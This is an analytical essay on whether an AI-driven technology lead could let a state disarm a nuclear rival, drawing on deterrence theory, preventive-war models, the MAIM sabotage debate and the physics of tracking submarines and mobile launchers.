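Jervis, in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), defends the assured-destruction school, which holds that a reliable second-strike capability against the enemy's cities is enough. Further superiority adds nothing unless it amounts to a disarming capability. Critics have always replied that a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe, and that a failure of deterrence would be catastrophic. The damage-limitation school would prepare for that failure by aiming at the rival's nuclear forces. Winter-Levy says that most academics favour assured destruction, while damage limitation has long been American government policy.

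Simple arithmetic supports the case for assured destruction. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 180, and the same success against China's whole stockpile would leave 62. Jervis also objects to how some officials have measured victory, by comparing how well each side would come out of a war. Harold Brown, as secretary of the Air Force, told the Senate in 1968 that the Soviets might not be deterred if they expected to recover several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 called for forces that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis thinks this measure leaves out politics, because a leader deciding whether to fight should weigh the destruction against what the war is about, and few disputes are worth losing twenty cities even if the other side loses two hundred.

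The damage-limitation school replies that losing twenty cities would be far worse than losing two, with many millions more dead. The argument is strongest if war could start through accident or misjudgement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which does not advocate fighting nuclear wars, says it is asking too much to believe that deterrence will work without fail for another eighty years. If it fails, a government that could have saved most of its cities but chose not to prepare would find that choice hard to defend.

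Damage limitation could also affect bargaining when nobody fires a weapon. In a nuclear crisis, each side takes steps that raise the risk of war, hoping the other will back down first. A side that weighs gains against losses will keep going only while the probability of war is below the value it places on the disputed issue divided by its losses in a war. In the following illustration, both quantities are measured in cities, and the rival values the issue twenty times as much as the leader does.

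| | Value of the issue | Cost of a war | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, expecting to lose 20 cities | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Rival | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Leader, expecting to lose 2 cities | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |

The leader should back down first if it expects to lose twenty cities, but if it expects to lose only two, it can outlast a rival that cares far more about the outcome. Pimpale has this kind of power in mind when he writes that a state able to win a nuclear war would have enormous leverage even if it never fought one.

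However, the advantage is fragile because it depends on a forecast of the leader's losses. If the leader thinks it is equally likely to lose two cities or twenty, its expected loss is eleven, the highest risk it will accept drops to 0.9 per cent, and the rival can outlast it again. The rival must also believe the forecast, or it will keep going, expecting the leader to back down.

Limiting damage to this extent would also be very hard against a large arsenal. If each weapon that arrived destroyed one city, an attacker would have to stop 98.9 per cent of Russia's deployed warheads to lose no more than twenty cities, and 99.9 per cent to lose no more than two. Against China's whole stockpile, the figures are 96.8 and 99.7 per cent. These figures are too high to the extent that some warheads would fail or be aimed at military bases. Against an arsenal of fifty warheads, the figures fall to 60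 and 96 per cent. Damage limitation is therefore much more realistic against a small nuclear power than against another great power.

Historical evidence gives little support to the damage-limitation school's claim that superiority makes rivals back down in crises. Preble and Ruiz (2026) find the claim seriously flawed in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Jervis sees even the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as more of a compromise than an American victory, since President Kennedy was unwilling to push the Soviets as hard as he could.

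Defense Priorities' *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* grants that critics of the nuclear revolution may be right about some of the technology, quoting the scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that protecting an arsenal is now "far more difficult than it was in the past". But it finds that most political leaders do not seem to believe anyone can win a nuclear war. They threaten mutual defeat or uncontrollable escalation, and work hard to avoid catastrophe when a crisis gets too close to war.

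That is good evidence about leaders who expected terrible retaliation. But no leader facing another nuclear great power has yet had advisers who could credibly promise to limit the damage to a city or two, so the record provides little evidence of how a leader would act on that promise. Winter-Levy regards the question as political, since how much damage a country would find unacceptable depends on the stakes and on its leaders' psychology. He thinks that level would be very hard to define in advance.

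### What a lead is worth if deterrence holds

If the rival can still retaliate, the leading state has to use its advantage in some way other than a first strike. Winter-Levy, following Schelling and Jervis, argues that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome and will run a greater risk of nuclear war tends to win. According to Waltz, a state trying to keep its own territory usually has a stronger will than one trying to take it, which would favor the defender.

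West Berlin is an example of a great power holding a place where its local position was very weak. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a discussion of Jervis's work, describes the crisis that began in 1958, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first threatened the Western presence in the city. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Western troops would have had to attack vastly superior forces to fight their way through. Western troops nevertheless stayed until after the Cold War.

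Besides Russia, Winter-Levy and Lalwani use North Korea as their main modern example. The American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get what it wants there. Winter-Levy adds that sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a very mixed record, at best, of coercing nuclear-armed states.

Nuclear weapons cannot fully explain North Korea's defiance of the United States, which began decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. Winter-Levy himself mentions that the United States, despite overwhelming technological superiority, lost to North Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A technological lead is hard to turn into political control even over an opponent that cannot retaliate against the leading state's cities. The comparison with North Korea supports the view that a richer and more advanced state often fails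 to get its way, but it does not show how much of the failure is due to nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons also do not let their owners extract much from other states. Acton and Panda, two nuclear policy analysts, conclude that the weapons give some political power, mostly to states that are otherwise weak. North Korea used its programme to keep the United States in stop-start negotiations for more than twenty years and won some energy aid, but it never got the broader political settlement it wanted.

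A leader in AI could gain much more in places where its rival would not risk nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so a nuclear threat would not have been believable. The side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win such proxy wars. A state with much better AI might therefore start or support many more of them, while avoiding invasions of any country that could retaliate. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

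Strategists noticed during the Cold War that if both sides are sure nobody will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting smaller ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis gives examples of violence that nuclear weapons failed to prevent. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border when both had the bomb. In 1973 Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights, and Israel had no good reason to be sure that the Syrians would stop there. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, the Harvard scholar Stephen Walt accepts that a secure retaliatory force can deter attack but doubts that nuclear weapons have changed international politics as much as Jervis expected.

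Waltz thought that nuclear powers had little incentive to fight each other because they could safely make only small gains. But small gains add up, so a leading power might try to wear down its rival with a series of limited demands. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* offers Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers as evidence that nuclear threats are losing their force. Russia had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic weapons could provoke a nuclear response, but it did not respond to this one with nuclear weapons.

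But the Ukrainian case fits the balance of nerves quite well. Ukraine was defending its own territory against an invasion, so it had reason to run great risks. If a leading power pressed a rival for territory or a change of government, the rival would be in Ukraine's position and would care more about the outcome.

Gradual pressure could do more harm by making a deterrent unaffordable. A rival that lost allies, trade and revenue might be unable to pay for quieter submarines or new launchers, so a first strike that was hopeless when the pressure began could become feasible years later. Russia kept its arsenal through the economic collapse of the 1990s, but no opponent could then use advanced AI to search for its weapons.

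## The case that a lead brings instability rather than victory

A technology lead could cause a war even if it would not make a first strike succeed. Leaders base their decisions partly on what they expect a rival to be able to do in a year or five years, and they may act before anyone finds out whether they were right. Several writers therefore think that a large lead would mainly cause instability, and that the trailing state might be the one to attack.

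### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling explained how fear alone can start a war. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, F if it strikes first, and S if its rival strikes first. If it believes the rival will strike with probability s, waiting costs it s × S on average, so striking first is better when

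s > F / S.

When both sides have well-protected forces, striking first achieves little. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if it were struck first, 95 if it struck first, and nothing if neither side attacked. It would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming before striking first reduced its expected loss. But if new technology allows whoever strikes first to destroy most of the other side's weapons, the loss from striking first might fall to 20, and a suspicion of just over 20 per cent would be enough.

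Schelling argued that a temptation too weak to cause an attack by itself can also become strong enough through each side's guesses about the other. Suppose each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other simply wants to attack, which is too low to justify a strike. Each also knows that the other is afraid, and might add another 15 per cent for an attack made out of fear. The total is now 25 per cent, which is high enough to justify a strike. Each government can work out that the other has made the same calculation, so each has even more reason to strike, although neither wanted a war.

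The example treats the two sides as equals, but they would not be equal if one had a large lead. A trailing state that cannot destroy the leader's weapons gains little by firing first, because the leader will still retaliate. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, calls the "use it or lose it" argument a false dilemma. A state that fears a disarming strike has many options besides suffering one or striking first, and starting a nuclear war is the riskiest and most damaging choice.

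This is a good objection to the idea that a trailing state would attack deliberately. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a lead could cause war by mistake, because some of the trailing state's other options are dangerous too. A frightened government might put its missiles on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them, or automate retaliation. Any of these could make an accidental launch more likely, and the leading state would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

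In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon also argues that few leaders would think a premeditated first strike worth the risk, even if AI had improved their chances. He sees more danger in each side fearing that the other will strike first during an intense crisis or at the start of a war. He proposes making second-strike forces more robust, which he thinks states can do.

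### Why a declining state might fight now

The preventive-war argument covers a longer period, often years. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, describes preventive war as fighting because war now looks more promising than war later. Since war is costly for both sides, they should be able to find a bargain that both prefer. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to do so, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the explanation. The rising state would like to promise generous terms for the future, but once it is stronger, nothing will force it to keep its word. The declining state therefore fights now if it expects more from war than from the best offer the rising state can make now plus whatever it can secure later.

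A simplified version of the model shows what this depends on. Suppose the disputed territory or influence is worth 100 to the declining state, with 10 for having it today and 90 for having it ever after. Let w be its chance of winning a war today, v its chance tomorrow, and c the cost of the war. Fighting today is worth 100w − c. If the state waits, the rising state can give it everything today, worth 10. Tomorrow the rising state need offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is 90v − c. The declining state attacks when

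100w − c > 10 + (90v − c).

The part in brackets cannot fall below zero, because a state can always give in without a fight. The table assumes that the declining state's chance of winning will drop from 60 to 20 per cent.

| Kind of attack | Cost (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war | 5 | 55 | 23 | Attack |
| War that brings nuclear retaliation | 200 | −140 | 10 | Wait |
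| Limited attack with a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation | 25 | 35 | 10 | Attack |

In a conventional war with low losses, those losses appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the decision depends on how far power will shift. The declining state would wait if it expected its chance of winning to stay above about 56 per cent. A slow or small shift is therefore much less dangerous than a large, sudden one.

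Nuclear retaliation reverses the result. At these odds, an attack stops being worthwhile once the attacker's losses exceed 50, or half the value of what is in dispute. This agrees with the theory of the nuclear revolution. However, leaders who fear permanent subjugation may value what is in dispute so highly that they consider even the losses from nuclear retaliation to be less than half that value.

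The last row of the table is more worrying because it does not require leaders to hold extreme beliefs. A state that would never start a nuclear war might still try a limited attack that it expected to stay limited. With these figures, the attack is worthwhile if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below about 22 per cent. The calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that a limited attack would work as often as a full war and win just as much.

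The commitment problem also affects the deal Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China. Once the United States had superintelligence, China could not enforce the American promise of non-interference. China might therefore prefer to act before a window of vulnerability opened, meaning the period between the leader fielding a new capability and the rival fielding an answer to it.

### Fear of what AI might do

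An early study of AI and nuclear weapons, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), found that beliefs about the technology could matter as much as the technology itself. The study drew on three workshops that RAND, an American research organisation, held with nuclear specialists and AI researchers in 2017. The participants disagreed about whether AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces by 2040. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the rival could fool it.

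Geist and Lohn concluded that such a system could be destabilising even if it did not work, as long as the rival believed it did. They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a finished one, probably because the rival still has time to act before the system is finished and has little to gain by acting afterwards.

Their main example is Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to carry a very large warhead to the American coast. Russian television showed a briefing slide about it in 2015, in what most Western observers took to be a deliberate leak. Russian leaders worried that American counterforce weapons and missile defences were weakening their deterrent, and an underwater weapon avoids missile defences. The United States had far too few interceptors to stop a large Russian attack, so Russia was reacting to what American defences might become.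 Because Russia responded by building a new weapon rather than attacking, the case is much better evidence that a lead can cause arms races than that it can cause preventive war. The physicist Mark Gubrud expected a similar build-up before the arrival of molecular manufacturing, the proposed production of large objects by machines that position individual molecules.

Bostrom considered a more extreme possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technologies that could devastate civilisation unless governments changed how they control them. In his "safe first strike" scenario, nuclear technology turns out differently, so that either superpower can destroy the other's forces by attacking first and suffer little in return. Even leaders who were not reckless would be tempted to attack, if only because they feared that the other side would, and no higher authority could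 enforce a promise to refrain. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had mostly considered what one project could do with a decisive advantage. In the 2019 scenario, both sides might have a first-strike capability at the same time, so neither would be safe.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this kind of reasoning to the proposal that the United States race to build superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, that whoever finishes first will have a decisive military advantage. But if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, Chinese and Russian leaders would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival and to attack it before it was finished.

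They allow three exceptions. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but advocates of racing assume that they do. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might think they could still win the race. Only this last exception seems likely to hold for long, and it requires a close race that the United States might lose. If the United States pulled clearly ahead, as the advocates want, the exception would no longer apply.

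Katzke and Futerman suggest that, short of all-out war, a rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not risk nuclear escalation in response. This is the limited attack in the table. They also mention tactical nuclear weapons, but an attack using those would be much harder to keep limited.

Their argument is persuasive against anyone who believes that superintelligence would be decisive and that rivals know it, but it does not show that either belief is true. Fearon thinks that AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability and that fear of losing the race therefore does not justify extreme measures. Mueller points out that China might be content to let the Americans finish first if it expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. Espionage would then make more sense for China than sabotage.

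Writers also disagree about whether states could agree to stop. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it knew the other was doing so. Inspections could provide that assurance. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which hostile behaviour is better for each side whatever the other does. In his one-round game between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other. Breakthrough weapons and pre-emptive strikes worsen the outcome. Adding shared dangers to the game, such as AI that does not do what its makers intend, can make cooperation possible again.

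The models' results differ mainly because their assumed payoffs differ. A government that expects to win safely faces something like Root's first game. One that thinks even the winner might lose control of its AI is closer to the situation Katzke and Futerman describe, and has more reason to accept inspections.

It is also unclear whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that most of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and security. The preventive-war model gives another reason to doubt Kreps, because in that model rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. Her proposal would work best if the leading states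 progressed at about the same rate and could see this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect the others to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI, and so would not try. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure, according to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

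Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a prediction. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and they expect that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained the power to overwhelm it. The threat of sabotage would therefore exist whether or not anyone adopted it as a policy. To make it less dangerous, they advise states to build data centres away from cities, make clear how they would escalate, and allow enough inspection to show that a project is not a bid for dominance.

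Critics say that MAIM lacks the clear trigger that made mutual assured destruction work. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI progress has no red line as obvious as a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet these conditions.

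Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that governments would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there might be no single moment when an attack was clearly necessary. If there were one, a state that passed it unnoticed might then be able to block any attack. Each side would therefore have to watch the other obsessively. In an earlier response to MAIM, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

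Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. He says that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, more than the other could hit without nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit them all, however, if it only had to delay a project long enough to catch up. But a delay would not end the problem, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly, risking escalation each time.

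Mazarr's most basic objection is that the Cold War comparison behind MAIM is backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, but peace under MAIM would depend on each side being ready to attack first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to endanger their survival, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. The measures in the original proposal also partly answer the objections. Inspection would make progress easier to observe, and agreement on how each side would escalate would make the red lines less uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues focus particularly on projects in which AI systems take over AI research, since these could produce a sudden lead. The automation of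 AI research is a more definite warning sign than "superintelligence", although it can also happen gradually.

These answers are only partly convincing. Rivals would have to agree on inspections while they trusted each other very little, and inspectors would learn where the most valuable targets were. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack politically easier. That would make the threat of sabotage more believable and increase the temptation to carry it out.

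The critics have the better argument about MAIM as a policy, especially because its threat depends on judgements that a frightened government could easily get wrong. But they have not disproved the prediction behind it. Leaders who believed that a rival was months away from being able to disarm them might attack whether or not their doctrine called for it. Mazarr replies that American and Chinese leaders do not seem to think this way so far, though he accepts that this could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared.

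### Resilience instead of threats

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative that relies less on threats. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

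Mueller's earlier chapter explains how a state could make its AI facilities more resilient by concealing, defending, and hardening them, and by keeping spare capacity elsewhere, including in allied countries. Most of the expense comes at the start, and the precautions might slow AI progress. An attacker could also look for whatever the defender had left unprotected. Attacks that take few resources are especially hard to deter through resilience. An attacker may lose very little if a cyberattack fails, so it might be worth trying even with a small chance of success.

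In the preventive-war model, one part of the strategy, protecting the AI industry, lowers w, the attacker's chance of success today. If w in the conventional case fell from 60 to below 28 per cent, waiting would become the better choice. The other part, the ability to counter new weapons, raises v, the chance of holding out tomorrow. This makes a state less desperate if it falls behind, and does more than lowering w to remove the cause of the fear.

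However, American resilience would mainly reassure Americans. If the United States made its AI projects impossible to sabotage, Chinese leaders who thought those projects threatened their deterrent would have one less way to stop them short of war. These leaders would feel safer only if China's own forces were resilient too. Concealing data centres would also conflict with the inspections that both Hendrycks and colleagues and Katzke and Futerman rely on.

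Mazarr tries to address the rival's fears more directly. He proposes combining resilience with more openness, visible restraint in using new capabilities, and formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind. He admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two countries trust each other so little. The promises would be more believable if each side knew that the other could survive a broken one.

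### Who holds the lead

Kroenig objects that most writing about technology and nuclear stability treats states as interchangeable. He points out that bakers and arsonists both use fire, but for different ends. He regards the United States and its allies as status quo powers that would use a lead to preserve the international order, and China and Russia as revisionist powers that would use one to change it. A lead held by the United States might therefore make nuclear war less likely.

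His main evidence is that after the Cold War the United States had a large military and technological advantage over its great-power rivals but did not attack them or their allies. He also cites a database of international crises, according to which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and nuclear-armed opponents.

Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Russia could still destroy American cities after the Cold War, so American restraint then does not show what the United States would do if it could disarm a rival safely. The Soviet Union was well behind in nuclear weapons for the first half of the Cold War. Some of the crises it started may have come from a wish to change the existing order, and others from fear of falling further behind, as when it put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

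Kroenig also argues that unequal power is associated with peace and equal power with war. When two states are closely matched, each may overestimate its chances, while an obvious difference makes the outcome easier to predict and a settlement easier to reach. This usefully corrects the assumption that parity is always stable, but it concerns how unequal the two sides are, whereas the preventive-war argument concerns how fast the balance is changing. The transition to a world with one clear leader might be very dangerous even if that world would be peaceful once everyone had accepted it. Kroenig accepts that rapid shifts in power can cause war.

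The trailing state would also have to believe that the leader was a status quo power. Kroenig writes that Russia resents the spread of the American alliance system to its borders, which suggests that Russian leaders do not see the United States that way. As a more recent reason for doubt, Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has written that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A rival could reasonably ask what a future American government would do with that superiority.

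Kroenig is more convincing about how a war might begin if China or Russia took the lead. He expects them to use an advantage against a neighbour, such as Taiwan or a country in eastern Europe, and to hope that the United States would accept the result. If the United States fought instead, either side might eventually use nuclear weapons to avoid losing. Better conventional weapons, or even a mistaken belief in having them, might be enough for such a war to begin, without any breakthrough in finding submarines or intercepting missiles.

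## Whether submarines and mobile missiles can be found

The three positions differ first on whether a leading state could find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker must know where a weapon is when the strike arrives, so finding it once is not enough. A submarine moving at 5 knots, or about 9 km an hour, can travel 222 km in a day. A day-old sighting therefore leaves a circle of about 155,000 square km to search, which is larger than Greece. The area grows with the square of the time since the sighting. The table compares a submarine with a mobile launcher that averages 40 km an hour.

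| Age of the sighting | Area a submarine could have reached | Area a launcher could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 square km | 310 square km |
| 1 hour | 270 square km | 5,000 square km |
| 6 hours | 9,700 square km | 181,000 square km |
| 24 hours | 155,000 square km | 2.9 million square km |

These are upper limits, because coasts restrict where submarines can go and launchers mostly stay on roads. Even so, a searcher who looks only once a day can hardly track either one.

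### How seawater hides a submarine

Radar, radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, but low-frequency sound can, so navies search mainly with sonar. Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the searcher. It shows the direction of a noise but gives little information about its distance, so the searcher has to manoeuvre and compare bearings. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, which works even against a silent submarine. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has time to avoid the searcher.

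Submarines are now so quiet that passive sonar often detects them only at short range. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment would work in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide and connects the East China Sea to the Pacific. The study estimated that an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a large array on the seabed would detect one at 5 to 63 km. Submarines also have trouble detecting each other. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

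Detection ranges vary so much because sea conditions vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where some Russian missile submarines patrol, noise has recently been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, or tenfold in power, as shipping increases. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

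Searchers have looked for signals other than sound. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an instrument can typically detect this from about 1 km away. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at 6 km, as some developers of quantum sensors claim to do, requires an instrument about 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick adds that a decoy with a similar magnetic field would very easily fool such an instrument. A submarine's electric field is even less useful, because it fades into the background within tens of metres.

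A moving submarine also leaves a wake that can disturb the surface. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a detailed image as the satellite moves, can observe the surface at night and through cloud. American and Soviet researchers studied this method intensively from the 1970s, and it works in some conditions. But the traces are much weaker when the submarine is slow and deep or the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol have little need to move fast.

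Satellites might use lasers to detect submarines below the surface directly. By Stefanick's figures, a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times in one pass, which would take a laser of about 2 kilowatts. An advanced state could probably build that. Cloud is the harder problem, because it blocks lasers and covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Whenever cloud interrupts the search, the area in the table starts growing again.

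Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

### False alarms and what AI can add

A searcher can make a sensor more sensitive, but it will then produce more false alarms. Suppose a satellite system divides 10 million square km of ocean into squares of 1 square km and checks them all every hour. If it wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000 squares, it produces 100 false alarms an hour, while the area may contain about ten submarines. Raising the detection threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the system miss more real submarines.

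The problem gets worse when the searcher tries to join separate detections into a track. A few false alarms that fall roughly in a line look just like a submarine on a steady course, and a new detection may fit several existing tracks. In theory, if false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can fail completely even with unlimited computing power.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours how he thinks AI could most plausibly help find submarines. Machine learning would combine sonar, magnetic readings and radar images of wakes with intercepted signals and reports from spies, and would pick out faint patterns that people miss. Underwater drones could fill some of the gaps. AI might also break into the systems a navy uses to communicate with its submarines, which would make the search unnecessary.

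Combining sensors helps because their errors differ. In the satellite example, if a second sensor checks each alarm and wrongly confirms one in 100, false alarms fall from 100 an hour to one. But if each sensor detects a real submarine 80 per cent of the time, requiring both to detect it lowers the detection rate to 64 per cent. A better method is to combine the raw measurements before judging whether either sensor has detected anything, so that two weak signals can add up to a convincing one. AI may be very good at this. However, the sensors must then transmit far more data, and a drone that transmits under water may reveal itself.

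The sensors' mistakes are also not always independent. A storm, for example, makes the sea noisier and hides wakes from radar. Deep neural networks have improved some sonar tasks, but according to Stefanick, published ones still do worse when the signal is weak compared with the background. Better analysis cannot recover information that no sensor collected. But a large lead in science might produce new sensors, so Aschenbrenner's point about wholly new technology is harder to answer than any claim about faster analysis.

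### Tracking Soviet submarines

The best evidence that a navy can follow missile submarines comes from the Cold War. The United States moved first in passive sonar, making its own submarines quieter and laying a network of listening arrays, called SOSUS, off its coast and at the narrow passages Soviet submarines had to use to reach the open ocean. According to an article carried by Strategic Study India (2015), American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments from the early 1960s to the late 1970s and were prepared to attack them.

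Some American officers thought this was enough to threaten the whole Soviet submarine force. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, said that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". He believed it could have done something "quite serious" to those submarines at very short notice. If Winter-Levy's view that the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike refers to submarines alone, it is hard to reconcile with Jeremiah's account. The view is much easier to accept for the Soviet arsenal as a whole, which also had missiles on land. Jeremiah's memory of his confidence is also weaker evidence than a record of how many submarines evaded tracking would be.

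The Soviet Union was slow to discover how easily American sonar could detect its submarines. Strategic Study India dates the decline of the American advantage to the mid-1970s, after a spy ring led by John Walker revealed the problem. The Soviet navy then obtained the technology to make its submarines quieter. It also came to rely on bastions, areas close to home where aircraft, ships and attack submarines can protect the missile submarines.

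This history supports both sides of the debate. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to respond to better tracking, and the Soviet Union eventually did. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China. But the Soviet recovery came after more than a decade, and it depended on spying, including by a US Navy traitor, that revealed how well Soviet submarines were being tracked.

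### Searching the bastions

Russian and Chinese missile submarines still operate mostly near home, in areas that Stefanick estimates at about 3 million square km for each country. He works through a hypothetical search using assumptions that favor the attacker. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines and know which fifth of the area each one is in, so two can search each fifth. The attack submarines move at 10 km an hour, detect anything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

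If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they may enter water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding any one of them rises more and more slowly. The usual formula for the chance of success after t days is

1 − e^(−t/63).

It takes about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and still only 77 per cent after 180.

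By the same formula, AI would have to help searchers cover the water nearly 300 times as fast to find all five submarines within a day with 95 per cent confidence. Sonar with ten times the range would still leave them almost 30 times too slow. An attacker would need to watch the whole area at once or track the submarines continuously so that it never had to search for them.

Stefanick therefore considers the most plausible method to be following each submarine from the time it leaves port in peacetime. A retired American naval intelligence officer recommended this for China's submarines in testimony to Congress in 2018, because he doubted that the navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. Following them would occupy much of the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022 and would also have to protect aircraft carriers and supply ships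 in a war over Taiwan.

The defender can use the time to search for the hunter. A missile submarine can lead a pursuer past hidden sensors on the seabed, and ships and aircraft can then chase the pursuer. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely to detect the hunter on a given day as the hunter is to detect the missile submarine, the defender will detect first about 75 per cent of the time. The defender can also use active sonar freely, since a seabed transmitter does not need to be concealed. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls China's current undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War, so American hunters can expect more resistance in future.

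American submarines are even harder to find, because they can patrol tens of millions of square km of open ocean. A relay of underwater drones could follow them, each passing the trail to the next. Stefanick assumes that the drones could signal to each other over 10 km and calculates that covering 10 million square km would require about 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical, and at present costs it surely is. But Pimpale imagines AI making it affordable to put 100,000 interceptors into orbit, and a state that could do that might also be able to afford 100,000 drones. Signalling is a harder problem than cost, because a drone loud enough to reach its neighbour 10 km away might also alert the submarine.

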